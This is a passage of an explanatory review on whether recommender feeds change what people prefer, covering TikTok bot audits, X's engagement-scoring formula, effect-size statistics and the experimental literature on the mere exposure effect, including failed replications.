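# How strongly repeated algorithmic exposure can change what people prefer

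## What counts as reshaping a preference, and how the change is measured

Recommender systems select and order the items each user of a service sees, such as videos on TikTok, posts on X or products in an online shop. They usually rank items by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to watch, like or buy, so people see the same kinds of things repeatedly. Psychologists have studied since the 1960s how repetition alone can increase liking, an effect they call mere exposure, and critics of social media suspect that feeds now do something similar to a large part of the population. Much of the disagreement over how far this is true comes from people counting different things as a change of preference.

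A change in taste can leave the same trace in a video app's logs as changes that leave the user's tastes as they were. For example, cooking clips might go from one in thirty of the videos a user sees in January to one in two by March, and she might watch most of them to the end. She may have come to like cooking, which would be a change of taste. The other explanations involve no such change. She may have liked cooking for years, and the app has only become better at finding videos that suit her. She may have learned that ten-minute dinners exist and that there are videos about them, which helps her eat decently on weekdays, as she already wanted to. Or the app may now offer her little else, and she watches whatever it shows her.

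Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that once an algorithm keeps retraining on its users' behaviour, engineers struggle to tell whether the system has learned about the users, whether the users have changed, or whether the system has taught them to behave in ways that score well. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) models a consumer who discovers his tastes only by trying things. If a provider shows him a narrow selection, he learns about his existing tastes slowly and perhaps wrongly, and his evaluations can shift and contradict one another as though he were making up his preferences on the spot.

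The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known accusation against recommender systems in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he wrote that algorithms built to maximise clicks change users' preferences so that the users become more predictable. Freitas-Groff, in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubted that existing ones did. Introducing someone to a new YouTube channel makes them more likely to click on its next video, but the extra clicks may reflect only new information, not a change in what they want with their information held constant. That standard is demanding, perhaps too demanding, since a person who has watched two hundred hours of a channel has probably acquired more than information.

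A feed can also fill with cooking videos when no person is using the account. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts through American servers for up to 16 days. A language model judged each video, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked those that matched its instructions and skipped the rest after a second or two. Thirty-two accounts started with 25 cooking videos and 25 on a contested topic such as vaccination or US politics. Together, the two subjects quickly rose to around 70% of the feed, and nearly all of those videos were about cooking. Another 32 accounts started with only the contested topic and watched cooking videos only if they happened to appear. Cooking still came to dominate the feeds of accounts assigned to climate change, vaccination or the flat earth, but accounts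 assigned to US politics continued to get mostly politics, with cooking making up about a quarter of their feeds.

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from the summer of 2024. Bots instructed to like food videos got feeds that were between 36.5% and 85.5% food, compared with 0.6% to 3.6% for bots instructed to like gaming videos. The rise began on average after about 140 videos, or roughly an hour of watching. The bots followed the same rule for what to watch throughout, so their preferences did not change, but to someone with only the viewing logs, it would have looked as if a user was growing keener on food.

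The bots in these audits behave far more uniformly than people do. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) also found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and soon out of date. Baumann and colleagues had no neutral feed for comparison, because TikTok removed the bots that had no interests. The exact percentages may therefore not hold for human users today, but a feed clearly can narrow around a viewer whose preferences are fixed.

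### How ranking produces repetition

TikTok describes its own system as a sequence of steps. The system retrieves a large pool of videos that have passed moderation, predicts for each how likely the user is to like, share, finish or skip it, combines the predictions into a score, and sorts from high to low. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* lists the videos a person has already watched among the signals for predicting how long they will watch the next one. X published its ranking code in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and in the version of that May X (2026) gives the score of a post as a weighted sum:

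score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

The actions include liking, replying, reposting and lingering on a post. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 2 for watching to the end and −50 for a report, a cooking clip with probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.001 for those actions scores 0.10 + 1.20 − 0.05 = 1.25. A news clip with probabilities of 0.08, 0.30 and 0.002 scores 0.58 and ranks lower.

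That sum is not reduced when one cooking clip follows another. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so ten similar clips get similar scores and reach the top together. The user watches some of them, the model uses that viewing history to make its next predictions, and the scores of similar clips rise again.

Companies do limit repetition in their feeds. X lowers the scores of repeated authors, and TikTok replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar, such as those that use the same sound. In Baumann and colleagues' study, the gaming bots' feeds narrowed most, but on average about a third of their videos still came from outside gaming. X also removes posts that the user has already seen. Feeds therefore mostly repeat a kind of thing (another pasta recipe, another post attacking the same politician) and much less often the identical item, whereas the classic experiments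 on mere exposure repeat the identical picture or word.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that training a system for long-term engagement can reward it for moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, for instance because more content exists for them. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulative influence occurs in practice.

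### Preference, attitude, belief and behaviour

A preference is a lasting tendency to like or choose one thing over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are comparative, so someone who prefers cooking clips ranks them above something else, such as football. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a single object, such as a party, a brand or a cuisine. Many studies of social media measure attitudes, and their results bear on preferences only to the extent that liking one thing more changes how it ranks against the alternatives.

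Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish mental states about what the world is like, such as beliefs, from those about what it ought to be like, such as preferences. Behaviour is what a person does, such as clicking, watching, buying or voting. In their account, preferences and behaviour influence each other, because people act on what they like and also come to like what they have been doing.

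Preferences can depend on beliefs. Someone who thinks that fluoride prevents cavities will prefer fluoride toothpaste, and may drop the preference on losing the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of change from a change in values or tastes, and notes that some authors think underlying preferences never change. It cites evidence against that view, including the effects of blood sugar, hormones and age on what people want, and the ordinary experience of outgrowing childhood pleasures. The distinction suggests a rough test for the cooking viewer. If she would lose interest on hearing that the recipes do not work, her preference rested largely on a belief.

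Whether a person should welcome a change in their preferences is a separate question. Ashton and Franklin want recommender systems to take account of meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, and would presumably welcome a feed that brought this about.

### What clicks, ratings and surveys reveal

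*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) sets out the distinction engineers draw between explicit feedback, such as ratings and stated interests, and implicit feedback, such as clicks. Economists draw a similar line between stated and revealed preferences. Both kinds of evidence have well-known faults, but the faults of clicks are more serious here because what people click depends on the options they are shown.

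Suppose a viewer is always twice as likely to pick a given cooking clip as a given clip of any other sort. When two of the ten clips on offer are about cooking, she picks cooking 4/(4 + 8) = 33% of the time. When seven of the ten are, she picks it 14/(14 + 3) = 82% of the time, though her preference hasn't changed. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat preferences as unobserved and infer them from choices by assuming a rule for how people choose from a given list. Some assumption is unavoidable. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, observation cannot reveal both what an agent wants and how rationally it acts.

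Engineering papers tend to use "preference" more loosely. *MEMOIR* (2026), which tests a recommendation method on Amazon reviews, measures "preference drift" by combining the change in the mix of categories a user engages with, the variation in their average ratings, and the share of items new to them. A shop could change the category mix and the share of new items by rearranging its front page, without changing anyone's taste.

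Even when people choose freely from a balanced set of options, their clicks may be a poor guide to what they would endorse. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with considered ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Many people, for example, deplore heated moral arguments online but engage with them anyway. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), which draws on the experience of people who build these systems, likewise treats engagement as an indicator of value that never fully matches it. People also click on some things to influence what the software shows them. Emily Weinstein, who studies teenagers' use of technology at Harvard, says in *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (Mineo, 2026) that young people knowingly shape their feeds, though they don't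 understand all the ways they do so.

Ratings come closer to measuring liking than clicks do, but people judge the same object differently when they see it alone than when they see it beside an alternative. Surveys can measure beliefs and attitudes that clicks don't reveal, but they depend on honest answers and on how the questions are worded.

The most useful evidence therefore comes from experiments that randomly assign people to more or less exposure and then give everyone the same options or questions, preferably some time after the exposure has stopped. Random assignment balances earlier tastes across the groups on average, and offering everyone the same options removes differences in what they can choose from. People may still answer differently because the exposure taught them something about the options, so a researcher who wants to isolate a change of taste has to measure beliefs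 as well.

### Reading the size of an effect

Such experiments report results in several units. The standard deviation (SD) describes how far scores typically lie from their average. If ratings of cooking clips on a seven-point scale average 4 with an SD of 1.5, and roughly follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall between 2.5 and 5.5. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the SD, so if one group rates the clips 0.6 points higher than the other, d = 0.40. Hedges' g corrects d for small samples, lowering it by about 4% when a study has twenty people and by almost nothing when it has hundreds. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. In an experiment, one of those quantities can be whether a person had the exposure.

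For two groups of equal size, R Documentation's *d_to_r {effectsize}* gives a conversion that reduces to

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

The pooled laboratory result for mere exposure is r = 0.26, which converts to d = 0.52 / √(1 − 0.0676), or about 0.54. *Converting from d to r to z* (Pustejovsky, 2014) provides different methods for different study designs and notes that the literature gives conflicting advice on such conversions, so 0.54 is best taken as a rough equivalent.

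A d is easier to picture when converted to the chance that a randomly chosen treated person scores higher than a randomly chosen untreated one. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same SD, the difference between the two people's scores, measured in those SDs, averages d and has an SD of √2. The chance is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is about 65% for a d of 0.54, 61% for 0.40 and 53% for 0.12, with 50% meaning no effect. *Not normal* explains how to count the chance directly, by comparing every treated person with every untreated one. The customary labels of small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8) add little to this. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls them arbitrary and gives the example of a programme that reliably reduces suicides with a d of only 0.1.

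A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. With n people in each of two groups, the interval around a small d extends about 1.96 × √(2/n) to either side. A hundred people per group gives ±0.28, which is too wide to distinguish a d of 0.12 from zero. Doing that takes more than 500 people per group.

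Small studies are also prone to publication bias, which inflates estimated effects when null results go unpublished. With twenty people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If journals publish mainly significant results, a true effect of 0.2 appears in the literature as 0.64 or more, and averaging the published studies does not correct the inflation.

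Trials on live platforms have a different problem. When a trial assigns users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed, some will switch back. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as originally assigned, whichever feed people then used. This measure preserves the benefit of randomisation but usually understates the feed's effect on people who use it. If a feed shifts its users by 0.15 SD and a fifth of the people assigned to it never use it, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.12 SD.

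Effect sizes from laboratory and field studies cannot be compared directly, because "one SD" may refer to different things. In many laboratory studies, each participant rates many items, some repeated and some new, and the SD can describe the spread of one person's ratings across items. A field trial normally uses the spread across people. If repetition adds half a point to a person's ratings of shapes, and those ratings have an SD of 1 point, then d = 0.5. The same half point added to people's ratings of a politician, with an SD of 2 points across people, gives d = 0.25. Other laboratory studies divide by the SD of people's changes between conditions. When people's ratings in the two conditions correlate at 0.8, that SD is only 0.63 times the SD of the ratings themselves, so the same shift gives a d about 1.6 times as large. *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations*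 warns against the related mistake of applying conversion formulas for separate groups to studies that measure the same people twice.

If the SD is calculated across one person's ratings, the 65% also becomes the chance that this person rates a random repeated item above a random new one, rather than a comparison between two people. It doesn't measure how far repetition would move her relative to other people.

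## Mere exposure: the size and shape of the effect in pooled experiments

Psychologists suspected long before the 1960s that people come to like what they encounter often, but most of their evidence was correlational or loosely controlled. In *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) reviewed this evidence and then ran the experiments that gave the effect its name. In the correlational evidence, the likeability of a person described by each of 555 English adjectives correlated at 0.83 with the logarithm of the word's frequency in print. High-school students also liked roses far better than cowslips, but Zajonc pointed out that growers may plant so many roses because people already like them.

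### The first controlled experiments

For his first experiment, Zajonc recruited 72 people and told them it was about pronouncing foreign words. He used twelve seven-letter nonsense words, such as "nansoma" and "zabulon". Each participant saw ten of the words in random order, two each at frequencies of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 25 times, and never saw the other two. Each of the 86 times a word was presented, the experimenter showed it on a card for about two seconds and pronounced it, and the participant repeated it. Zajonc then told participants that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each meant something bad or something good.

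Some words sound nicer than others, so the experimenter varied how often each word was shown to different participants. Some people saw a given word 25 times, while others saw it once or never. All twelve words got better average ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. If exposure made no difference, that would happen in about one in 4,000 experiments.

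In the second experiment, participants only looked at Chinese-like characters, which they could not pronounce. In the third, they looked at yearbook photographs of men and rated how much they might like each man. The effect appeared for eleven of the twelve characters and nine of the twelve faces. Between no exposure and 25 exposures, the average rating rose from 2.56 to 3.61 for the words, from 2.67 to 3.78 for the characters and from 2.79 to 3.61 for the faces. Repetition moved all three from slightly below the neutral point of 3 to slightly above it. Only the experiment with faces asked about liking, while the other two asked participants to guess at meaning, which is closer to a belief.

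Ratings rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Going from 5 exposures to 25 therefore added about as much as going from 1 to 5, and things that people already know well should hardly respond. Suppose that the rating of a word grows in proportion to log(1 + n), where n is the number of times a person has met it, and that the first 25 exposures add the 1.05 points that Zajonc measured for words. For someone who has already met the word a thousand times, another 25 exposures add

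1.05 × log(1026/1001) / log(26) ≈ 0.008 points

Zajonc used similar reasoning to explain why the psychologists Amster and Glasman found no effect when they repeated common English words. A cooking clip probably falls between new and familiar, since the viewer already knows about cooking but may not have seen the dish before.

Repetition may also affect what people choose. Zajonc describes an experiment by Becknell, Wilson and Baird in which women saw slides of nonsense syllables up to ten times, then chose between boxes of nylon stockings branded with the syllables. They tended to take the box with the syllable they had seen more often.

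Albert Harrison, whose work Zajonc also cites, found that people tended to explore most what others liked least. He asked one group how much they liked various nonsense words, characters and faces, and measured how much another group explored them. The two measures correlated at between −0.60 and −0.69. Software that ranks posts higher when people linger on them, as X's formula does, could therefore promote posts that people are curious about but don't like.

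### The average effect and what changes it

Bornstein's *Exposure and Affect* (1989) pooled 208 experiments from the two decades after Zajonc's paper and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, or a d of about 0.54. Squaring the correlation shows that exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings.

The true average may well be lower than Bornstein's 1989 estimate, which came from published studies and predates most methods for adjusting an average for publication bias.

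*Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) summarizes Bornstein's finding that the effect was stronger for complex stimuli than for simple ones, when exposures were brief and relatively few, and when some time passed before the rating. Children showed weaker effects than adults. The effect was also somewhat weaker for paintings and line drawings than for other stimuli, according to *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, which cites David Stang's observation that most experiments with paintings left no delay before the second viewing.

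These comparisons can mislead because the experiments differed in many ways at once. In Bornstein's analysis, for example, exposures of under a second produced larger effects than longer ones, but very brief exposures are also the ones that people fail to notice. The experiments in *Exposure Is Not Enough* kept the duration equal, and the effect appeared only when people were aware of the stimulus.

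The order of presentation made a large difference too. Zajonc mixed many stimuli together, whereas other experimenters showed each participant a single stimulus repeatedly. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) report in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* that Bornstein found a moderate effect for mixed sequences and no significant effect for a stimulus shown alone. Relative exposure may therefore matter more than the absolute number of exposures. Spacing can matter even within a mixed list. In *When twice is better than once*, younger and older adults liked repeated items more if other items came between the repetitions, but not if the repetitions were consecutive.

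A feed that scatters pasta recipes among other videos is closer to the conditions in which repetition increased liking. If the laboratory results carry over, rules like TikTok's that stop near-identical clips from appearing back to back might make repetition more effective.

### Where liking stops rising

A single average says little about the shape of the curve. Suppose that ratings of a clip after n exposures follow

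rating = 3 + 0.10n − 0.0025n²

If viewers' liking ratings rise from 3 to 4 over the first 20 exposures and fall back to 3 by the fortieth, an experimenter who compares no exposure with 20 exposures will find a gain of one point. One who compares no exposure with 40 will find no gain, even though viewers respond the same way in both experiments.

In *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) estimated 268 curves from 81 articles. For each investigation, they regressed average ratings on the number of exposures and on its square, as Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) explain in *Discovery Dynamics*. A positive coefficient on the number of exposures (the slope) and a negative one on its square (the quadratic term) together describe an inverted U. The curve peaks at the slope divided by twice the size of the quadratic term. For example, a slope of 0.10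 and a quadratic term of −0.0025 put the peak at 0.10 / (2 × 0.0025) = 20 exposures.

Overall, Montoya and colleagues found an inverted U. It appeared for exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute, but not for those in between, and in experiments that collected ratings after the whole series of presentations. It also appeared for every kind of visual stimulus, but for sounds the fitted curve fell first and rose later. *The uncanny valley of familiarly unfamiliar voices* reports a similar pattern among 238 students who heard spoken sentences. They liked voices they had heard two or five times less than unfamiliar ones, and liking increased only for voices they had heard eight times. Montoya and colleagues concluded that no existing theory adequately explained their findings.

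They also disagreed with Bornstein about showing one stimulus repeatedly. He found no significant effect, while they found the inverted U for both single stimuli and mixed sequences. The two results are compatible if people tire of a single stimulus early, because averaging across the rise and the fall can give a result near zero. The results on exposure duration are harder to reconcile. Bornstein's suggest that shorter exposures work better, but that doesn't explain why the inverted U disappears for exposures between ten seconds and a minute and then returns for longer ones.

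An inverted U in the fitted coefficients is weaker evidence of boredom than it looks, because a quadratic also bends downwards when it is fitted to a curve that merely levels off. For example, the function log(1 + n) never falls, but the quadratic that best fits its values at Zajonc's six exposure counts (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 25) peaks at about 20 exposures and then declines. Most researchers were looking for a rise in liking, so publication bias probably exaggerates the slope, and its effect on the peak is hard to guess. The best evidence for a decline comes from experiments in which the ratings themselves drop.

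In some experiments, liking rises with repeated exposure and then falls, but the turning point varies widely, and nobody has found one that holds in general. Szpunar and colleagues cite an experiment by Zajonc and others in which liking for reproductions of artworks rose until the fifth exposure and then fell steadily. When the experimenters repeated it with nonsense syllables and photographs of men, liking rose and did not fall. Other experiments found no decline after 80 or more exposures. *Headlines win elections* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 10 presentations tend to produce a reliable effect, and that the effect can reverse for certain stimuli, especially from about 30 presentations on.

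Sguerra and colleagues at the streaming company Deezer studied repeated exposure outside the laboratory, using the logs of 125,000 users of a large music streaming platform. Each user had encountered at least one of 124 newly released songs 40 times within two months. The researchers counted a user as interested whenever a song played for at least 30 seconds. Interest rose over the first few exposures and then declined, with a fitted peak at 12. For songs from classic rock albums, which most of the listeners presumably knew already, interest only declined.

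But the rise was small. According to the published coefficients, the chance that a user let a new song play rose from about 78.9% at the second exposure to 79.5% at the twelfth, then fell to roughly 75% by the fortieth. Sguerra and colleagues say the quadratic curve doesn't fit the data completely, so the actual rise may have been steeper. Most of these users were also already fans of the artists, so they had little room to become more enthusiastic. The sample leaves out people who tired of a song after five plays and stopped hearing it, and they might have shown an earlier peak.

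### Focused and incidental listening

Whether people tire of something may depend on how closely they attend to it. Szpunar and colleagues tested this with 15-second excerpts of recorded orchestral music. Forty students each heard six excerpts, two of them twice, two eight times and two 32 times. Half the students had to identify the lead instrument every time, which made them listen closely. The other half heard the excerpts quietly in the left ear while a Stephen King story played in the right, and pressed buttons whenever the narrator said "the" or "and". Everyone then rated those six excerpts and six new ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

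The focused listeners liked the music best after eight plays. Their average ratings ranged from 3.50 to 4.65, and after 32 plays they liked an excerpt no more than one they had never heard. The incidental listeners liked the excerpts more with each increase in plays, up to 32. Each group had twenty people and the play counts were widely spaced, so the experiment is better evidence that the two curves differ than of where the focused listeners' peak lies, which could be anywhere between 2 and 32 plays.

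Their other experiments used bare sequences of five to nine notes. Students who counted the notes in piano sequences liked them about equally at every exposure count, and average ratings stayed between 3.72 and 3.85 even after 64 plays. Students who heard the sequences in the background came to like them more, though they could barely tell which ones they had heard. When the sequences were played on six different instruments and the focused listeners had to identify the instrument, their liking peaked at four plays. The rise and fall were less than half as large as for the orchestral music.

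The orchestral results fit a two-factor model that Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1970. In this model, an unfamiliar thing becomes more pleasant as it proves harmless, but boredom grows with each exposure, so liking rises until boredom outweighs this gain. Close attention would make boredom grow faster. But attention doesn't always reduce liking. In the six experiments of *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, people's liking for repeated letters, non-words and abstract images grew more when they mentally rehearsed them.

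Both kinds of attention occur in a video feed. Someone may focus on a recipe video to the end but hear its background song only incidentally. She could get tired of the recipes while still growing to like the song.

### How long after exposure researchers have measured liking

Zajonc collected his ratings straight after the last presentation, and so did Szpunar and colleagues. Bornstein found stronger effects when some time passed before the ratings, which suggests that the liking doesn't disappear immediately. But a delay doesn't seem to be necessary. Stang, Faranda and Tantillo (1977), in *Learning mediates the exposure-attraction relationship*, showed nonsense syllables to 36 undergraduates, who rated them either immediately or after a delay filled with mental activity meant to help or hinder rehearsal. In all three conditions, pleasantness rose with the logarithm of exposure.

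Abraham Maslow's 1937 experiment, which Zajonc describes, used a longer delay than most. Maslow showed participants 15 paintings by great masters on four successive days. Six days after the last showing, he presented them again, mixed with 15 unfamiliar paintings matched by artist. The participants liked the familiar paintings more. Zajonc had reservations about this and similar early work because the experimenter was often the participants' own instructor and had voiced preferences beforehand, and participants often answered aloud in front of one another.

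Several experiments spread the exposures over weeks. In the 1920s, Moore and Gilliland played records to their students once a week for 25 weeks, and liking increased for the classical music but not for the jazz. In a more recent experiment, listeners heard unfamiliar pieces 28 times over about four weeks and liked them more and more, whether the pieces were simple or complex, which suggests that well-spaced repetition can delay boredom. But participants in such experiments give their ratings during the exposure period, so the results can't show how much of the liking lasts after it ends.

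Exposure changes a preference, in the sense of a lasting tendency, only if the increased liking persists. Zajonc listed the stability of the effect as an open question in 1968, and few experimenters since have followed up with participants more than days or weeks after the last exposure.

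## Mere exposure: failed replications, rival explanations and limits

Several newer experiments followed much the same procedure as those in the pooled analyses but found a very small effect or none.

### The failure with faces

Jason Chow, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, and his colleagues hoped to use mere exposure to help older people settle into care homes. Repeatedly seeing photographs of the staff and other residents might help new residents warm to them sooner. The team first wanted to check whether the effect was stronger in older people than in younger ones. Young (2022) described the result for the British Psychological Society in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*.

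The team ran four very similar experiments, each with about 50 people aged 18 to 35 and 50 aged about 65 to 80. Participants looked at 24 faces with neutral expressions, one at a time and some more often than others, and identified each person's gender so that they would pay attention. Five to ten minutes later they saw the same 24 faces and 24 new ones, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they thought they would like each person. Neither age group preferred the faces they had seen more often. In all four experiments the researchers found "substantial evidence against" an effect of repetition.

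The result held after excluding people who had done badly at identifying gender, and it did not depend on whether people took part at their most alert time of day. Both age groups liked the younger faces more than the older ones, so the ratings could detect a difference in liking. But a preference for young faces may be much larger than any effect of repetition, so the ratings might still have missed a smaller effect.

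Chow and colleagues suggest that mere exposure may show a decline effect, in which a finding shrinks as researchers test it more widely. This describes a pattern more than it explains one, but it is plausible because small early samples and publication bias would produce that pattern. They also suggest that faces may resist the effect because they matter so much socially. That is less convincing, since Zajonc found the effect for nine of his twelve faces. Finally, they suggest that people hesitate to say they would like or dislike a stranger on looks alone. Such hesitation should push ratings towards the middle of the scale, yet these participants rated younger faces above older ones. If hesitation is the reason, repetition could still increase liking outside the laboratory, where nobody has to give a rating.

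Another experiment with neutral faces had a mixed result. In *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference*, the control group rated faces they had seen at 4.27 and new faces at 4.30. Two groups who had meditated beforehand rated the faces they had seen about 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than the new ones. The three groups together had only 72 people, so the difference between groups may not replicate.

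### Larger samples and mixed results

For *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues recruited 3,623 visitors to a research website for three experiments. They preregistered the third, publishing their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data. In that experiment, people saw one invented food brand twelve times, another twice and a third not at all, then rated all three from 1 to 9. On average, the 956 people in the analysis rated the brand they had seen more often in each pair 0.09 points higher. Dividing this by the standard deviation of people's differences gives an effect size (d) of 0.05. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 52% of comparisons favour the brand seen more often, compared with 50% if repetition has no effect.

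The first two experiments used nonsense words and found a difference of 0.13 points (d = 0.07), whereas Zajonc's participants had shifted by about a point on a seven-point scale. Showing a brand more often also added very little once people had seen it. Among participants who correctly remembered which brand had appeared more often, a brand seen twice scored 0.19 points higher than an unseen one, but a brand seen twelve times scored only 0.04 points higher than one seen twice, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

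Before giving their ratings, many of these participants took a test that measured liking indirectly, for example by how quickly they could sort a word together with pleasant words. The test showed them every word or brand many more times, which might have diluted the effect, but the order of the tasks made no clear difference to the ratings. Two of the three indirect tests found an effect, with d between 0.06 and 0.18, and the third found none.

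Recent experiments with art have given little support to the mere exposure effect. In *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, Smith (2025) showed 87 people abstract paintings three times each, and they liked these paintings no more than new ones. The next experiment used only the 20 paintings whose ratings had gained most from repetition in the first. New participants liked these no more when they were repeated, so the earlier gains were probably chance. Another group rated how much the same paintings moved them, and gave the repeated ones ratings 0.23 SD lower. Smith then tested Chinese characters, which have often produced the effect, and 36 students rated the repeated ones 0.12 SD more beautiful. That sample is too small to distinguish a small effect from none.

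In *The cognitive-affective mechanisms of the mere exposure effect*, Pestonji's first three experiments, completed by 2022, also found no effect. She modelled her next experiments on two published ones that had found strong effects, and this time the effect appeared. Her last experiment replicated one of these results. The effect therefore seems to be real under some conditions, but a researcher can follow a reasonable procedure and miss it.

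Positive results from small experiments are harder to interpret. In *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect*, 24 people preferred advertising images they had seen before to new ones (d = 0.48). In an experiment of this size, an effect has to reach a d of about 0.42 to be statistically significant, so any positive result will be fairly large and anything smaller will count as a failure.

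### Exposure without awareness

Some psychologists hold that exposure works best when people don't notice it. If they are right, someone could change an audience's tastes without giving it a chance to object. The classic experiments flash a picture for a few thousandths of a second and immediately cover it with another pattern. In one by Bornstein and D'Agostino, liking rose more for pictures shown for 5 milliseconds than for those shown for 500. But when Newell and Shanks compared 40 milliseconds with 400, liking rose only for the pictures that people had seen longest and most often, which were also the ones they recognised best.

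Experimenters usually checked for awareness by asking people afterwards which pictures they recognised. But people can forget pictures they saw, so this test can count visible pictures as invisible. *Exposure Is Not Enough* avoided this problem by asking after every presentation. It also showed each picture to one eye for a full second while showing rapidly changing patterns to the other, which usually makes people see only the patterns.

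The first of these experiments tested 1,005 students with meaningless outlines. Repetition slightly increased liking for the visible outlines (d = 0.17) but not for the hidden ones (d = 0.02). The researchers drew no strong conclusion from this, because the difference was not reliable when they compared the two directly in the 544 students with complete data for both. Their second experiment used faces, and again they found the effect only for the visible ones.

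In *Pupil Response and the Subliminal Mere Exposure Effect*, Yoshimoto, Imai and colleagues (2014) found a mere exposure effect for patterns that people could not consciously identify. Participants' pupils were smaller on average when the effect occurred than when it did not. Pupils widen with mental effort, so the researchers took this as a sign that the patterns had become easier to process. Van Dessel and colleagues, however, reanalysed three earlier papers on invisible exposure and found mostly weak evidence. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. All but one of the reported effects had a factor below 3, which researchers conventionally regard as weak evidence.

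The evidence that exposure changes preferences when people can't consciously perceive it is therefore weak. The question also matters little for feeds, because people see and hear what a feed shows them. They often forget it, though, as Szpunar and colleagues' incidental listeners forgot the melodies they had come to like. Forgetting may also weaken the effect of exposure. Van Dessel and colleagues found the effect most clearly in people who remembered which item had appeared more often, but the difference between this group and people who thought both items had appeared equally often was not reliable.

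### Ease, wariness and salience

Zajonc thought that people are slightly wary of anything new, and that the wariness fades as they meet it repeatedly and nothing bad happens. This explains why repetition should have the most effect on unfamiliar things and why its effect should level off. It also implies that only the number of exposures matters, since a harmless thing is equally harmless whatever appears beside it. *Trait and state anxiety reduce the mere exposure effect* reports that anxious people show a weaker effect, which seems to conflict with Zajonc's explanation because they presumably have more wariness to lose. However, their wariness might also fade more slowly.

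A second group of explanations starts from fluency, the ease with which people process something. Repetition makes a word or a face easier to process. In one version, this ease is itself pleasant. In another, people notice the ease but mistake its cause, so when asked how much they like a word, they attribute the ease to liking it.

The mistaken-cause version makes unusual predictions. People should also judge repeated things brighter or truer when asked about brightness or truth, and there is evidence that they do. The effect should shrink when exposure is obvious, because people should correct the mistake once they realise that repetition is responsible. They should even pick the repeated item when asked which one they dislike. According to the anxiety paper, earlier experiments did not find this, and drawing attention to the ease of processing did not weaken the effect. Van Dessel and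 colleagues' indirect tests also count against this version, because they found an effect before anyone had asked participants about liking.

Van Dessel and colleagues favour a simpler process in which people notice that something is common and infer that it is good or at least safe. In earlier experiments, they told people that one word would appear often and another rarely, without showing either. The instruction alone changed how people evaluated the words. If exposure generally works this way, it changes liking partly by changing beliefs, and the effect should disappear when people learn that frequency is unrelated to quality.

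Mrkva and Van Boven proposed that repetition works largely by making things salient, meaning that they stand out from their surroundings. Because things stand out only in comparison with others, relative exposure should matter more than the absolute number of exposures. The account also predicts that repetition makes people's evaluations more extreme, and so helps things more if people already like them than if they dislike them.

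### Separating relative from absolute exposure

Mrkva and Van Boven first compared published experiments that had shown people Chinese characters nine times and measured liking on a scale from −3 to 3. When the other characters in the series appeared three times, people rated the characters shown nine times at 0.77 on average. When the others appeared 81 times, the average was 0.20, and at 243 times it was −0.02. Mrkva and Van Boven had to estimate some of these averages from published graphs. They also warn that the figures come from different experiments, so something other than relative exposure may explain the gap. Boredom is one obvious alternative, since a series with characters that appear 243 times is very long.

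They then ran five online experiments with American adults. In the first, 100 people watched slideshows of Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting. Average liking was 0.30 for items that appeared nine times, 0.05 for items that appeared three times and −0.28 for items that never appeared. People also said that the frequent items stood out more and felt more emotionally intense. In a statistical analysis, ratings of how much the items stood out accounted for about three times as much of the gain in liking as ratings of ease or of unease did. This kind of analysis cannot establish causes, particularly when each person gives all the ratings within a few minutes.

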